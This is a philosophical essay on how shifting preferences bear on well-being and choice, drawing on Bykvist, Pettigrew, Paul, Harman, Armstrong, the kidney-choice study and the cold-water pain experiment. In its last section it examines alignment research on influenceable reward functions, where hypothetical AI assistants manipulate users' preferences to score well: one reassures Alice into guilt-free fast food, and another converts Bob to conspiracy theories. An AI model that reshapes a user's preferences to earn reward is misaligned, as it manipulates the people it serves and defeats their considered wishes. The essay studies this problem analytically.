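| Life 3 | Life 2 | Life 3 | Life 1 |

She would prefer life 1 to life 2 if she led either of them. The same is true of her preference for life 2 over life 3, and of her preference for life 3 over life 1. Dominance then implies that life 1 is better than life 2, life 2 is better than life 3, and life 3 is better than life 1, even though her preferences are transitive in every life.

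Bykvist considers several other ways out. We could say that life 1 is better relative to one set of attitudes, but the person wants to know which life is better for her, not just which set of attitudes supports it. We could instead use the preferences she will actually have. The professor's life would be best if the philosopher became a professor, and the fiddler's life if the philosopher became a fiddler. But to find out which life was best, the philosopher would already need to know which one they were going to choose, which would leave them nothing to decide.

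Averaging each column of the grid would count every possible self's rating of every life. With ratings of −20 and 20, both lives would average 0, so a life the person would love would score the same as one she would detest. Bykvist thinks how good a life is doesn't depend on the opinion of a self who never leads it. Pettigrew's weighted average also leaves out such opinions, but it includes what the person thinks before she chooses.

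We could also subtract something for regret. Suppose a person rates her life at 20 but can imagine another she would rate at 100. If we subtract the difference, her score is 20 − 80 = −60, so a life she loves counts as bad because she can imagine a much better one. Regret can make a life worse, but Bykvist replies that her attitude to her life as a whole already accounts for the regret in it.

### What the diagonal costs

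We don't need a common scale when the person would favour one life and not the other. When she would favour both, we have to decide which self favours its own life more. Bykvist replies that we often make such comparisons, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how strongly a self favours a life by how much it prefers that life to something it is neutral about. This would give each self a zero point, which Aneri could not get from comparing ice creams. But we would have to assume that the two selves' neutral points are equally good, and someone who is hard to please may be neutral about things that would delight an easygoing person.

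Like the Unchanging Utility Solution, the diagonal also favours lives that make people easy to satisfy. Bykvist limits this by assuming that the preferences are autonomous and the lives equally worthwhile. He doesn't claim to explain when it is good for a person to acquire new desires and satisfy them.

The main drawback of Bykvist's view is its treatment of people like the dissident. It implies that emigrating is better for her, even though she would disagree whichever she chose. Much of the appeal of basing welfare on preferences is that it respects a person's own view of her life, but here Bykvist's view overrules a comparison on which both of her possible selves agree. *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), a later version of the argument, presents this as a conflict between the claim that a person's desires determine what is good for her and the claim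 that she must prefer what is better for her. Bykvist keeps the link between desire and what is good but allows that she may prefer the worse life for the rest of her days.

Some philosophers would say that the conflict disappears if we count only the preferences people would have with full information and no errors of reasoning. Bykvist doubts this, because what a fully informed person wants still depends on her character, and the two lives may give her very different characters. Telling each self how the other feels would help only if their attitudes were persistence-conditional. The dissident's belief in courage may not be conditional in this way.

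Defining ideal preferences as those that follow what is objectively desirable would guarantee agreement. But Bykvist objects that a life would then be good because it was objectively desirable, and the person's desires would contribute nothing to its goodness. Those desires couldn't break ties either, since an ideal self of this kind would be indifferent between two equally desirable lives.

### When a person cannot know what the new life is like

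Bykvist's comparison requires estimating how someone will feel about a life she has never led. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they could not learn in any other way. She illustrates this with Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can learn all about the physics of red objects, but she won't know what it is like to see red until she leaves.

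Paul thinks becoming a parent can be like this. To work out the expected utility of applying to adopt, a man has to know what utility he would assign to being a parent. That depends partly on what being a parent is like, which he can't know until he is one. So he can't do the calculation, and Paul concludes that he can't make the choice rationally in the standard way. He would lack this information even if his values stayed the same, so any change in them would be an additional problem.

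Her objection applies only if a rational decision has to come from weighing up utilities. Pettigrew imagines someone who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would. Taking it may well maximise his expected utility, given how likely rain is, even though he didn't think about rain. The prospective father could similarly make the choice with the highest expected utility without being able to calculate it, but this doesn't help him work out which choice to make.

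Paul suggests that the man ask whether he wants to discover what parenthood is like, just as someone might try a durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, to find out how it tastes. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else the man cares about. Deciding only by the moral value of adoption would work just as well without knowing what parenthood is like, and would be just as arbitrary.

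Pettigrew and several other philosophers reply that the man can treat his own future utility as uncertain. He can decide without knowing what being a parent is like, as long as he can estimate how likely he is to value it to various degrees. In Pettigrew's example, the man learns from other parents that 30 per cent of them give parenthood a utility of −12, 60 per cent give it 3, and 10 per cent give it 10. If he uses these percentages as his own probabilities, the expected utility of becoming a parent is 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If remaining child-free has a utility of 0, he should decide against adopting, even though 70 per cent of parents give parenthood a positive utility.

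Paul replies that someone who chose this way would be alienated from the decision, because statistics about other people would replace his own point of view. She compares it unfavourably with choosing between two flavours of ice cream by imagining eating each. Pettigrew answers that the man consults the statistics because they are evidence about what he will value. This is unlike adopting the majority's moral opinions out of fear of forming one's own. Pettigrew seems right, since a person can care about his own reaction while using other people's experiences to predict it.

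Sarah Moss objects instead that the man's probabilities do not amount to knowledge. He belongs to many groups besides parents in general, such as adoptive parents and anxious people, and the figures for those groups may be quite different. She holds that when the stakes are this high, probabilities that fall short of knowledge cannot give him a reason to act.

Pettigrew accepts that it would be careless to copy the general figures, but he thinks the man can include his doubts in the calculation. Suppose the man is anxious and thinks two cases are equally likely. In the first, parents like him match the general figures. In the second, half of them give parenthood −12, 45 per cent give it 3, and 5 per cent give it 10. The expected utility in the second case is −4.15, and averaging the two cases gives about −2.5. Pettigrew argues that such probabilities can be justified even if they are not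 knowledge, and that requiring knowledge would be too demanding. A doctor choosing a treatment from trial results also can't rule out that her patient belongs to a group in which the treatment works less well.

This answers Paul's objection about ignorance, but it doesn't solve Bykvist's problem. The figures predict how a parent would value parenthood, but they don't determine how much that should count against the man's present wish to remain child-free.

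Other parents' reports may also mislead him. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that it is possible to imagine parenthood beforehand, and that even if it weren't, a woman could decide rationally by relying on testimony about its value. But she considers the objection that parents giving this testimony will think about how glad they are that their children exist. They may wrongly treat their gladness as proof that having children was the better choice.

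### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide by imagining how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a philosophy paper and going to a film. She realises she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and concludes that she should work. This reasoning seems sensible.

But a fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby. She knows she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Harman thinks she should still wait until she is better prepared to be a mother. If she waited and had a different child in her twenties, she would be glad of that too, so the same reasoning supports both having a baby now and waiting. Harman also rejects the conclusion that both choices are reasonable, because the girl's life will go much better if she waits.

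Harman denies that the young mother's later gladness is a mistake. A mother can admit that things would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. The mistake is to infer from this later preference that the girl should already share it. If we expect to be better informed tomorrow, we should usually trust tomorrow's beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth. But reasonable preferences can change without any new information, because they depend partly on whom we love. The girl does not yet have a child to love, so she lacks the mother's reason for preferring that the child exist.

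Harman applies this to parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they may later love the deaf adult their child has become and be glad of their choice. She argues that being glad later doesn't justify the choice beforehand. She also claims that the parents should choose the implant because deafness limits a person's life, which she acknowledges is controversial. But her criticism of the reasoning doesn't depend on that claim.

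She still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that it is the better one. If she works on her paper, for example, she will be glad because working was the better choice. The evidence is unreliable when the gladness would come from misleading information, from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last condition applies to the fiddler, who will be glad to have moved to Sweden largely because the professor's life will have come to seem like someone else's.

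We also should not choose whatever we would be gladdest to have done. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely support her family. A fifth child would make her and the other four considerably worse off, but once she had the child, she would find it unbearable to think of the child not existing. If she does not have a fifth child, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent, because prudence does not stir feelings as strong as love does.

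Pettigrew uses the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She strongly prefers to wait, but if she conceives now, she will probably come to value that child more than any other she could have had. The scores below are invented to fit his description.

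| | Deborah's score now | Her later score for what she did | Her later score for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceive now | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Wait three months | 8 | 9 | 2 |

If Deborah reasons that she will be glad she conceived now, she is comparing the 9 she would then give to conceiving now with the 5 she would then give to waiting. Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong comparison, because she would value waiting at 5 only if she hadn't waited. He thinks she should compare how much she will value each life if she leads it, which is 9 either way, and also count her present values, which are 2 for conceiving now and 8 for waiting. With equal weights, conceiving now scores (2 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5.5 and waiting scores (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, so she should wait.

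This gives the right answer only because her later scores are equal. If her bond with the sick child were so strong that she gave that life 16, conceiving now would score 9, more than waiting. Pettigrew could reply that we should give less weight to a later self whose values are so far from Deborah's present ones. But it is hard to believe that the decision depends on how attached she would be, when the obvious reason to wait is the child's illness.

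Pettigrew concludes that this kind of reasoning is always deeply mistaken, even about whether to go for a run, because it relies on a comparison that should not affect the decision. Harman thinks that some reasoning of this kind is good, but she claims only that future gladness can be evidence that a choice is right, not that it makes the choice right. A comparison that has no place in Pettigrew's calculation could still be evidence of its result.

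### "I'll wish I hadn't"

Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has had a great novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will not meet them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Like the person considering marriage, she can expect to prefer whichever option she didn't choose.

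Pettigrew thinks the decision poses no special difficulty. Suppose Cheragh now scores writing the novel at 8 and not writing it at 5, and would keep those scores if she didn't write it. If she did write it, she would later score having written it at 6 and not having written it at 7. If her present and later scores get equal weight, writing averages (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 and not writing averages (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5. She should write the novel, although she will wish she hadn't. The 7 isn't counted because she would give that score to not writing only if she had written the novel.

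Her disappointment still matters if it changes how she values the life she has. If her book came to embarrass her so much that she scored having written it at 1, writing would average only 4.5, and she should not write it. Her choice should therefore depend on how bad her life as the book's author would seem to her, not on whether she would prefer another life.

In other cases, a person knows that she will prefer the same option whichever one she takes. Harman considers the principle that she should then take that option. This is Bykvist's Dominance applied to choices instead of welfare. None of Harman's examples refutes the principle, but she thinks it would fail if an experience could make it reasonable to regret a choice that was right and best in every relevant way. She considers torture as a possible example, finds no convincing case, and leaves the question open.

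Pettigrew rejects the principle with an example of two pills. One pill would make him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other would make him hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. He can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate. After either pill he will prefer chocolate to sorbet, but he should obviously take the first pill and enjoy the sorbet.

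However, the preference for chocolate concerns only the flavour. If he compared the whole menus, including the pills, he would presumably choose the one with the sorbet, whichever pill he had taken. In Voorhoeve's terms, his limited preferences favour chocolate and his extended preferences favour the sorbet menu. The story therefore doesn't show that we should overrule someone like the dissident, who compares whole lives and in either life would prefer to have stayed.

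Even if Bykvist is right that emigrating would be better for her, it doesn't follow that she should go, because people can have good reasons to choose a life that is worse for them. A utility function that measures her welfare could rank emigrating higher, while one meant to guide her choice could rank staying higher.

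## Telling mistakes and noise from real changes of mind

When someone's stated preferences change, their values may not have changed, although so far we have mostly assumed that they have. Suppose Aneri says in March that she prefers the conservation job, and in June that she would rather join the police. She may have come to value conformity more. But she may instead have heard a false rumour that the council is about to cut conservation officers' pay, or she may find the jobs so evenly matched that her answer depends on what sort of day she has had.

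If she believed a false rumour, we can ignore her June answer, because her values still favour conservation. If her answers vary at random around one steady preference, we should average them to estimate it. If her values have changed, both answers are accurate, and we have to decide how much weight to give each set of values.

Averages can hide the difference between random variation and a change of values. Suppose we ask Aneri five times how much better the conservation job would be than police work, with a negative number meaning it would be worse.

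| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Change of values | 4 | 4 | 4 | −3 | −4 | 1 |

The average of 1 is a reasonable estimate in the first row, where she has slightly preferred conservation all along, but not in the second, where she never had a slight preference for it. The average also depends on how often we happened to ask. If we had asked twice more after the change and she had answered −4 both times, the average would be about −0.4, which favours the police.

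### Correcting beliefs but keeping values

Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. His procedure counts the wishes for happiness and respect as preferences. If they are wrong about what the relationship would bring, an AI system using the finished utility function would steer them away from it.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers for a woman who wants to date a colleague. Each entry shows how far an outcome would satisfy one of her wishes. To get the total, we multiply each entry by the weight of that wish and add the results.

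| | Happiness (weight 5) | Respect (weight 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating him, as she imagines it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Dating him, as it would really be | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Staying single | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Correcting her mistake changes the prediction and reverses the recommendation, but her weights stay at 5 and 3. But she may also want to be with him for his own sake. If this wish has a weight of 2, dating him really scores 3.9, so she should do it even though she would be happier single. So we need to know which of her preferences depend on her beliefs about him. We could ask whether she would still want to date him if it made her neither happy nor respected. This question is short enough to be one of Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals.

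Armstrong would remove or qualify any preference that rests on a factual mistake. If someone wants something because they believe trees can think, the procedure can keep it as a preference about what to do if trees could think. He also counts some predictions about satisfaction as mistakes, because people often imagine that reaching a goal will satisfy them for years when they will soon get used to it.

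Armstrong does not correct bad values the way he corrects false beliefs, but the two often occur together. Suppose a landlord refuses tenants from some ethnic group because he thinks they don't pay their rent. If the records show that they pay as reliably as anyone else, we should drop his preference for other tenants. But if he immediately finds another reason to refuse them, he probably dislikes them whatever they do. Under Armstrong's rule, this dislike stays in the landlord's utility function, though he may have meta-preferences that reduce its weight.

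The rule also requires someone to decide which beliefs are false. This is easy with rent records but not with religion. If a woman fasts only because she believes God commands it, an atheist building her utility function would remove the preference and a fellow believer would keep it. Armstrong's distinction between errors and values doesn't avoid this disagreement, because whether God commands the fast is a question of fact.

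### Treating every change of values as a change of belief

Some philosophers think that changes of value are themselves changes of belief, about what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution, and says Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. On this view there is one correct utility function, though nobody knows exactly what it is. How much a person values an outcome is their best estimate of its true value:

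U(o) = Σₖ P(k) × Vₖ(o)

Here Vₖ(o) is the value of outcome *o* according to the *k*th candidate function, and P(k) is the probability the person assigns to that function being correct.

People sometimes describe a change in their preferences as learning something. Pettigrew imagines new parents saying that holding their baby taught them the importance of family, and Cheragh saying that finishing her novel taught her that writing one wasn't very worthwhile. If they are right, their later preferences are better evidence of what is valuable than their earlier ones, and someone who could foresee the later preferences should start moving towards them now.

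The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this kind for beliefs in 1984, called the Reflection Principle. It holds that a person's present confidence in a claim should equal the average of the levels of confidence they might have later, weighted by how likely they are to have each one. Someone who is certain that tomorrow they will think rain on Saturday 70 per cent likely should think so today. If they expect to end up at either 60 or 70 per cent, and consider these equally likely, they should now be at 65. In symbols:

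P(X) = Σᵢ P(i) × Pᵢ(X)

P(X) is the person's present confidence in the claim X. Pᵢ(X) is the confidence they would have in it if they ended up with the *i*th possible set of later beliefs, and P(i) is how likely they think that is. When the person is making a decision, all of these are probabilities on the supposition that they take a particular action.

Pettigrew applies the principle to Effie, who is twenty and doesn't mind whether she joins the army. She knows that by thirty she will value a military career either very much or very little. She thinks the two are equally likely and that enlisting won't affect which happens. She considers two utility functions that might be correct. Both assign 5 to civilian life, but one assigns 9 to life as a soldier and the other assigns 1.

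| | Confidence that soldiering is worth 9 | Value of enlisting | Value of not enlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she admires soldiering | 0.9 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she doesn't | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 |

The average of the two later values of enlisting is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5, the same as its value to Effie now. Not enlisting is worth 5 to all three selves, so she will reach the same conclusion whether she uses her present values or the average of her possible later ones. Pettigrew proves that this holds for anyone who satisfies the Reflection Principle and thinks that how the world turns out has no bearing on which utility function is correct.

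This works because Effie can't tell which way her values will change. If she knew she would come to admire soldiering, the principle would require her to admire it more already. People who can foresee how their values will change, as most of Pettigrew's characters can, violate the principle unless they adjust their values now.

They may be right not to. Suppose a man has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be nearly certain that he is floating in outer space. He shouldn't believe now that he is, because the drug will change his beliefs without giving him any evidence about where he is.

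Pettigrew considers a weaker principle, that people should defer to their later beliefs only if those beliefs will be rational and formed by a rational process. An objectivist could then tell Fernando to sign up for the charity scheme, on the grounds that his later view will be irrational.

But even the weaker principle is too strong. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando's partner, Franklin, wants to support health charities but knows that by retirement he will prefer educational ones. Franklin thinks both preferences are reasonable, and so is the way he will move from one to the other. He doesn't seem obliged to switch today. Similarly, if the evidence justifies any confidence between 44 and 47 per cent that the stock market will crash, someone might drift from 45 to 46 per cent without learning anything, so the later figure would be based on no better information than the earlier one.

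How far to defer to another opinion depends on how reliable it is. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which you and nine other people answer a series of questions from the same evidence. On each question, nine of the ten agree and are right, and everyone is the odd one out equally often, so you are 90 per cent confident of your answer. You then ask one of the others at random, and she disagrees.

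Suppose exactly one of ten people is wrong about something, you are one of the ten, and you pick one of the others at random and find that she disagrees with you. There was a 0.9 chance that you were right, in which case only one of the other nine would disagree with you, so the chance of being right and picking that person was 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. There was a 0.1 chance that you were wrong, in which case anyone you picked would disagree. These two possibilities are equally likely, so your confidence should fall from 90 to 50 per cent. If she had agreed, it should have risen to 100 per cent. The same reasoning applies if the other people are your own future selves.

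A consistent objectivist would therefore decide using their present beliefs about what is valuable, adjusted for any evidence their later opinions provide. This would solve the problem if there were one correct utility function, but Pettigrew doubts that the facts about value are exact enough to determine one.

Someone who shares Pettigrew's doubts can still treat some changes of value as learning. A man who thought caring for children was dull and then found it absorbing has learned something about the work. But much of a parent's new attachment comes from love for a particular child, and that love, as Harman argued, isn't evidence that the choice to have the child was right.

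### Moral judgements that change within days

It can be hard to tell whether someone's values have changed at all. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and earlier drinking habits.

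Participants could take part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and of the patients so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 people completed all five.

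On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone choosing by coin toss would depart from their usual answer about half the time. Answers were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the features were more evenly divided.

People also changed their answers more often when a pair was a close call by their own standards and when they took more features into account. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not merely random noise. But noise would also reverse close decisions more often than easy ones, so the link with difficulty doesn't rule out noise as the only cause.

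To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, estimating how much the participant cared about each feature. They measured how often a person's models from different sessions predicted the same choice in 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

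The researchers divided the participants into four groups by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then also narrowed down |
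| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

People in the third group seem to have steady values but give noisy answers. We can't conclude that the fourth group's values changed, because the two measures are not independent. If someone answers partly at random, each set of 60 answers will produce a somewhat different model even if their values stay the same. Keswani and colleagues suspect that some people in the fourth group were answering more randomly, and they found that this group took less time over each pair than the third.

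They then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. Neural networks each trained on a single person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that they trained on everyone's pooled answers, did worse overall, but its error rates for the two groups differed by only 5 points.

In another test, the researchers trained a network on one session and used it to predict answers in later ones. For the least stable group, the network's errors increased as participants answered more questions after the training session. The increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and fell just short of significance for the second. Steady noise would make a model equally inaccurate after two days and after a week, so the increase suggests that something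 changed. People's values may have changed, or they may have become more careless.

The same uncertainty applies to the people who came to use fewer features. They may have been tired and saved effort by concentrating on whatever mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues say we might then prefer their earlier answers, which took more of the information into account. But people often form their preferences while making choices, so these participants may have started with a complicated approach and gradually worked out what they cared about. If so, we should prefer their later answers. The researchers conclude that we can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a particular person, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

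The reasons people give can be unreliable too. When participants who finished all five sessions rated the features, those with stable answers claimed to care about more features than their choices seemed to reflect. They might still have cared about the neglected features but stopped attending to them, or they might not have known how they were choosing. The evidence is weak because two other comparisons of what people said with what they did found no significant differences between the groups.

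Asking the same question repeatedly can at least help detect a change. If someone gives their less usual answer 10 per cent of the time at random, any two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time, whether they are ten minutes or ten days apart. If answers within a session differ 18 per cent of the time but answers ten days apart differ 30 per cent of the time, something other than steady noise is affecting the answers.

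When people's answers to a question vary, we also shouldn't conclude that they care little about it. Armstrong's toy robot gave less weight to preferences that varied with the wording. In the kidney experiment, that rule would give the least weight to the hardest choices, but a choice can be hard because the person cares a great deal about both sides.

### Pain during and after

A preference can be stable and still rest on a mistake. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, done with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds but continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Within half an hour of starting, the students had to choose which trial to repeat.

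The long trial included all the pain of the short one plus some more, but 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat it. They had rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 while their hands were in the water. It averaged about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 points during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 were almost evenly split. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 people and no discomfort scale, 24 chose the long trial.

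Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience mainly by its worst and last moments. If we treat the reading at 60 seconds as the worst, it is also the last reading of the short trial, so the average of the two is about 8.4. The long trial has the same worst moment, but the extra, milder pain brings its last reading down to about 5.7 and the average down to about 7.

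Later work broadly supports the peak-end rule. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large and robust peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of how long an experience lasts. Results from everyday life were more mixed, partly because many of the studies were small. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people who recorded their moods several times a day for four weeks. People's best or worst experiences, and their most recent ones, disproportionately influenced how they later judged their well-being. But the influence depended on how the question was worded and on whether the researchers looked at single moments, days or weeks.

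The cold-water result may have another explanation. Shadmehr (2013), in *Surprisingly, when we recall a painful experience we seem not*, points out that memories fade, so the students may have relied on the ending because they remembered the beginning less well. However, Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which the worst and final moments of a colonoscopy also predicted how patients judged it a month later. Even if Shadmehr is right, a choice based on a faded memory could still be a mistake.

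Kahneman and colleagues think the students' choice of the long trial was a mistake. Most students wrongly said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and none mentioned any advantage that would make the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that the students would have kept their hands in the warming water if someone had offered them a dry towel after the first 60 seconds. Under Armstrong's rule, we should then keep the students' wish to avoid pain and discard their choice of the long trial.

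Suppose a doctor could add a short period of milder pain to the end of a procedure so that patients remembered it less badly. Kahneman and colleagues expect few patients would agree to this if the doctor explained it beforehand. But patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one, and we usually think people choose better when they have tried the options. The researchers doubt there is a straightforward answer to which preference should count.

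In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) argue that several rules that might settle such conflicts are all arbitrary. We could follow the self who is choosing now or the one who came first, but a self isn't wiser for being present or first. We could follow the majority of a person's selves, but the majority might be badly informed or short-sighted. They also quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks that the self having an experience may care too little about the self who remembers it, and vice versa. Mitrouchev and Buonomo conclude that we first need an account of what makes someone the same person over time.

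In the cold-water experiment, if a student would reject the long trial once he understood that it was the short trial plus 30 seconds of pain, his choice rested on a mistake. But a patient could understand that a longer procedure meant more pain and still accept it, because a less painful memory might spare her months of dread or make her more willing to come back for a check-up that could save her life. We can include both the pain and the memory in a utility function over histories and let her decide how much each matters. Her choice would then be a considered trade-off, even though the students made the same choice by mistake.

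### What a fully informed person would want

This suggests a simpler test, which is to ask what the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. The test gives good answers about the rumoured pay cut and dating someone for happiness he won't provide. It also explains why we should correct the student who thinks the longer trial hurt less.

But the test doesn't remove random variation. The participants in the kidney experiment had all the information about each imaginary patient and still gave different answers to the same questions. More facts might have made some choices easier, but the participants would still have had to weigh a long wait against extra years of life. Someone with no settled view about that may have no reason to answer the same way twice, even with full information.

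It is also unclear what being fully informed involves. A patient who has read an accurate description of both procedures may choose the shorter one, while a patient who has been through both may choose the longer. They might still disagree if each had the other's information, because a vivid memory may influence one of them more than a written description does.

Learning all the facts could also change a person's values. Since Armstrong allows only short questions, he can't define a person's preferences as whatever they would want after years of study. But he can correct particular beliefs in the synthesis without making the person learn all the information the AI system has.

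Some economists try to identify the periods when a person chooses well. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, according to Mitrouchev and Buonomo, hold that only a "fully rational" self should count. Mitrouchev and Buonomo object that a person's preferences may conflict even when the person is choosing well, and that people differ over when they were most mature. One person's life may make most sense to them at twenty-four and another's at sixty-seven.

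Even perfect information and reasoning might not settle what a person would want. As Bykvist argued, an informed person's preferences still depend on their character, which may differ between possible lives. Franklin could know everything about health and educational charities at both ages and still change his mind. The test therefore gives us a reason to discard a preference that no informed version of the person would share, but when informed versions disagree, we still have to decide how much weight to give each.

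## When the system that serves a person can change what the person prefers

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. Like Fernando's case, this is a conflict between a person's preferences at different times. But suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging good habits. It would then soothe her until she could eat fast food without guilt. She would be truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

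*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a difficulty that Aneri and the prospective father did not face. They were making choices for themselves that would also change them, whereas Alice's assistant acts for her and can change the preferences by which we judge its actions. When a preference is hard to satisfy, the easiest way for the assistant to score well may be to replace it with one that is easier to satisfy.

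### A model in which preferences can change

Programmers usually model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step and stays the same throughout. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

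Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, if the system takes action *a* when they are in *s* and θ.
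- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that someone in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

The system's actions can change the person as well as the world. A person in one cognitive state can also evaluate steps that occur in another, as we do when we say we would hate to be happily deceived. So to add up the rewards, we have to decide which cognitive state's preferences to use when scoring each step.

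We would still face this decision if we scored whole histories, as we did with the apples and oranges, and included the person's changing preferences in each history. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring histories can be turned into an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function, but we need to have the rule first.

Their main example concerns Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his ordinary outlook. He would give these rewards:

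| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his ordinary outlook and the system acts five times.

| Preferences that score the steps | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| His initial preferences | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × (−100) = −500 |
| His final preferences | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| His preferences at each moment | 5 × 10 = 50 | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 |

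In the last row, ordinary Bob scores the first step and the believer scores the other four. Over *n* steps, always showing him conspiracy theories scores 100*n* − 200 and never doing so scores 10*n*, so converting him gives the higher total if there are at least three steps. If we score every step by his final preferences, converting him gives the higher total even with one step, because the believer gives that step 100.

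Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here only because he starts with his ordinary outlook. If he started as a believer, the best policy by those preferences would be to show him conspiracy theories forever, and to convert him back if he lost interest. Asking him for his preferences again every few months might not help, because he would answer as a believer each time.

### Eight definitions of alignment

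Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should aim at when preferences can change. The table applies each definition to Bob, who starts with his ordinary outlook, and to Derek, a character they adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life of a poet.

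| Definition | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, for that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
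| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not change how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

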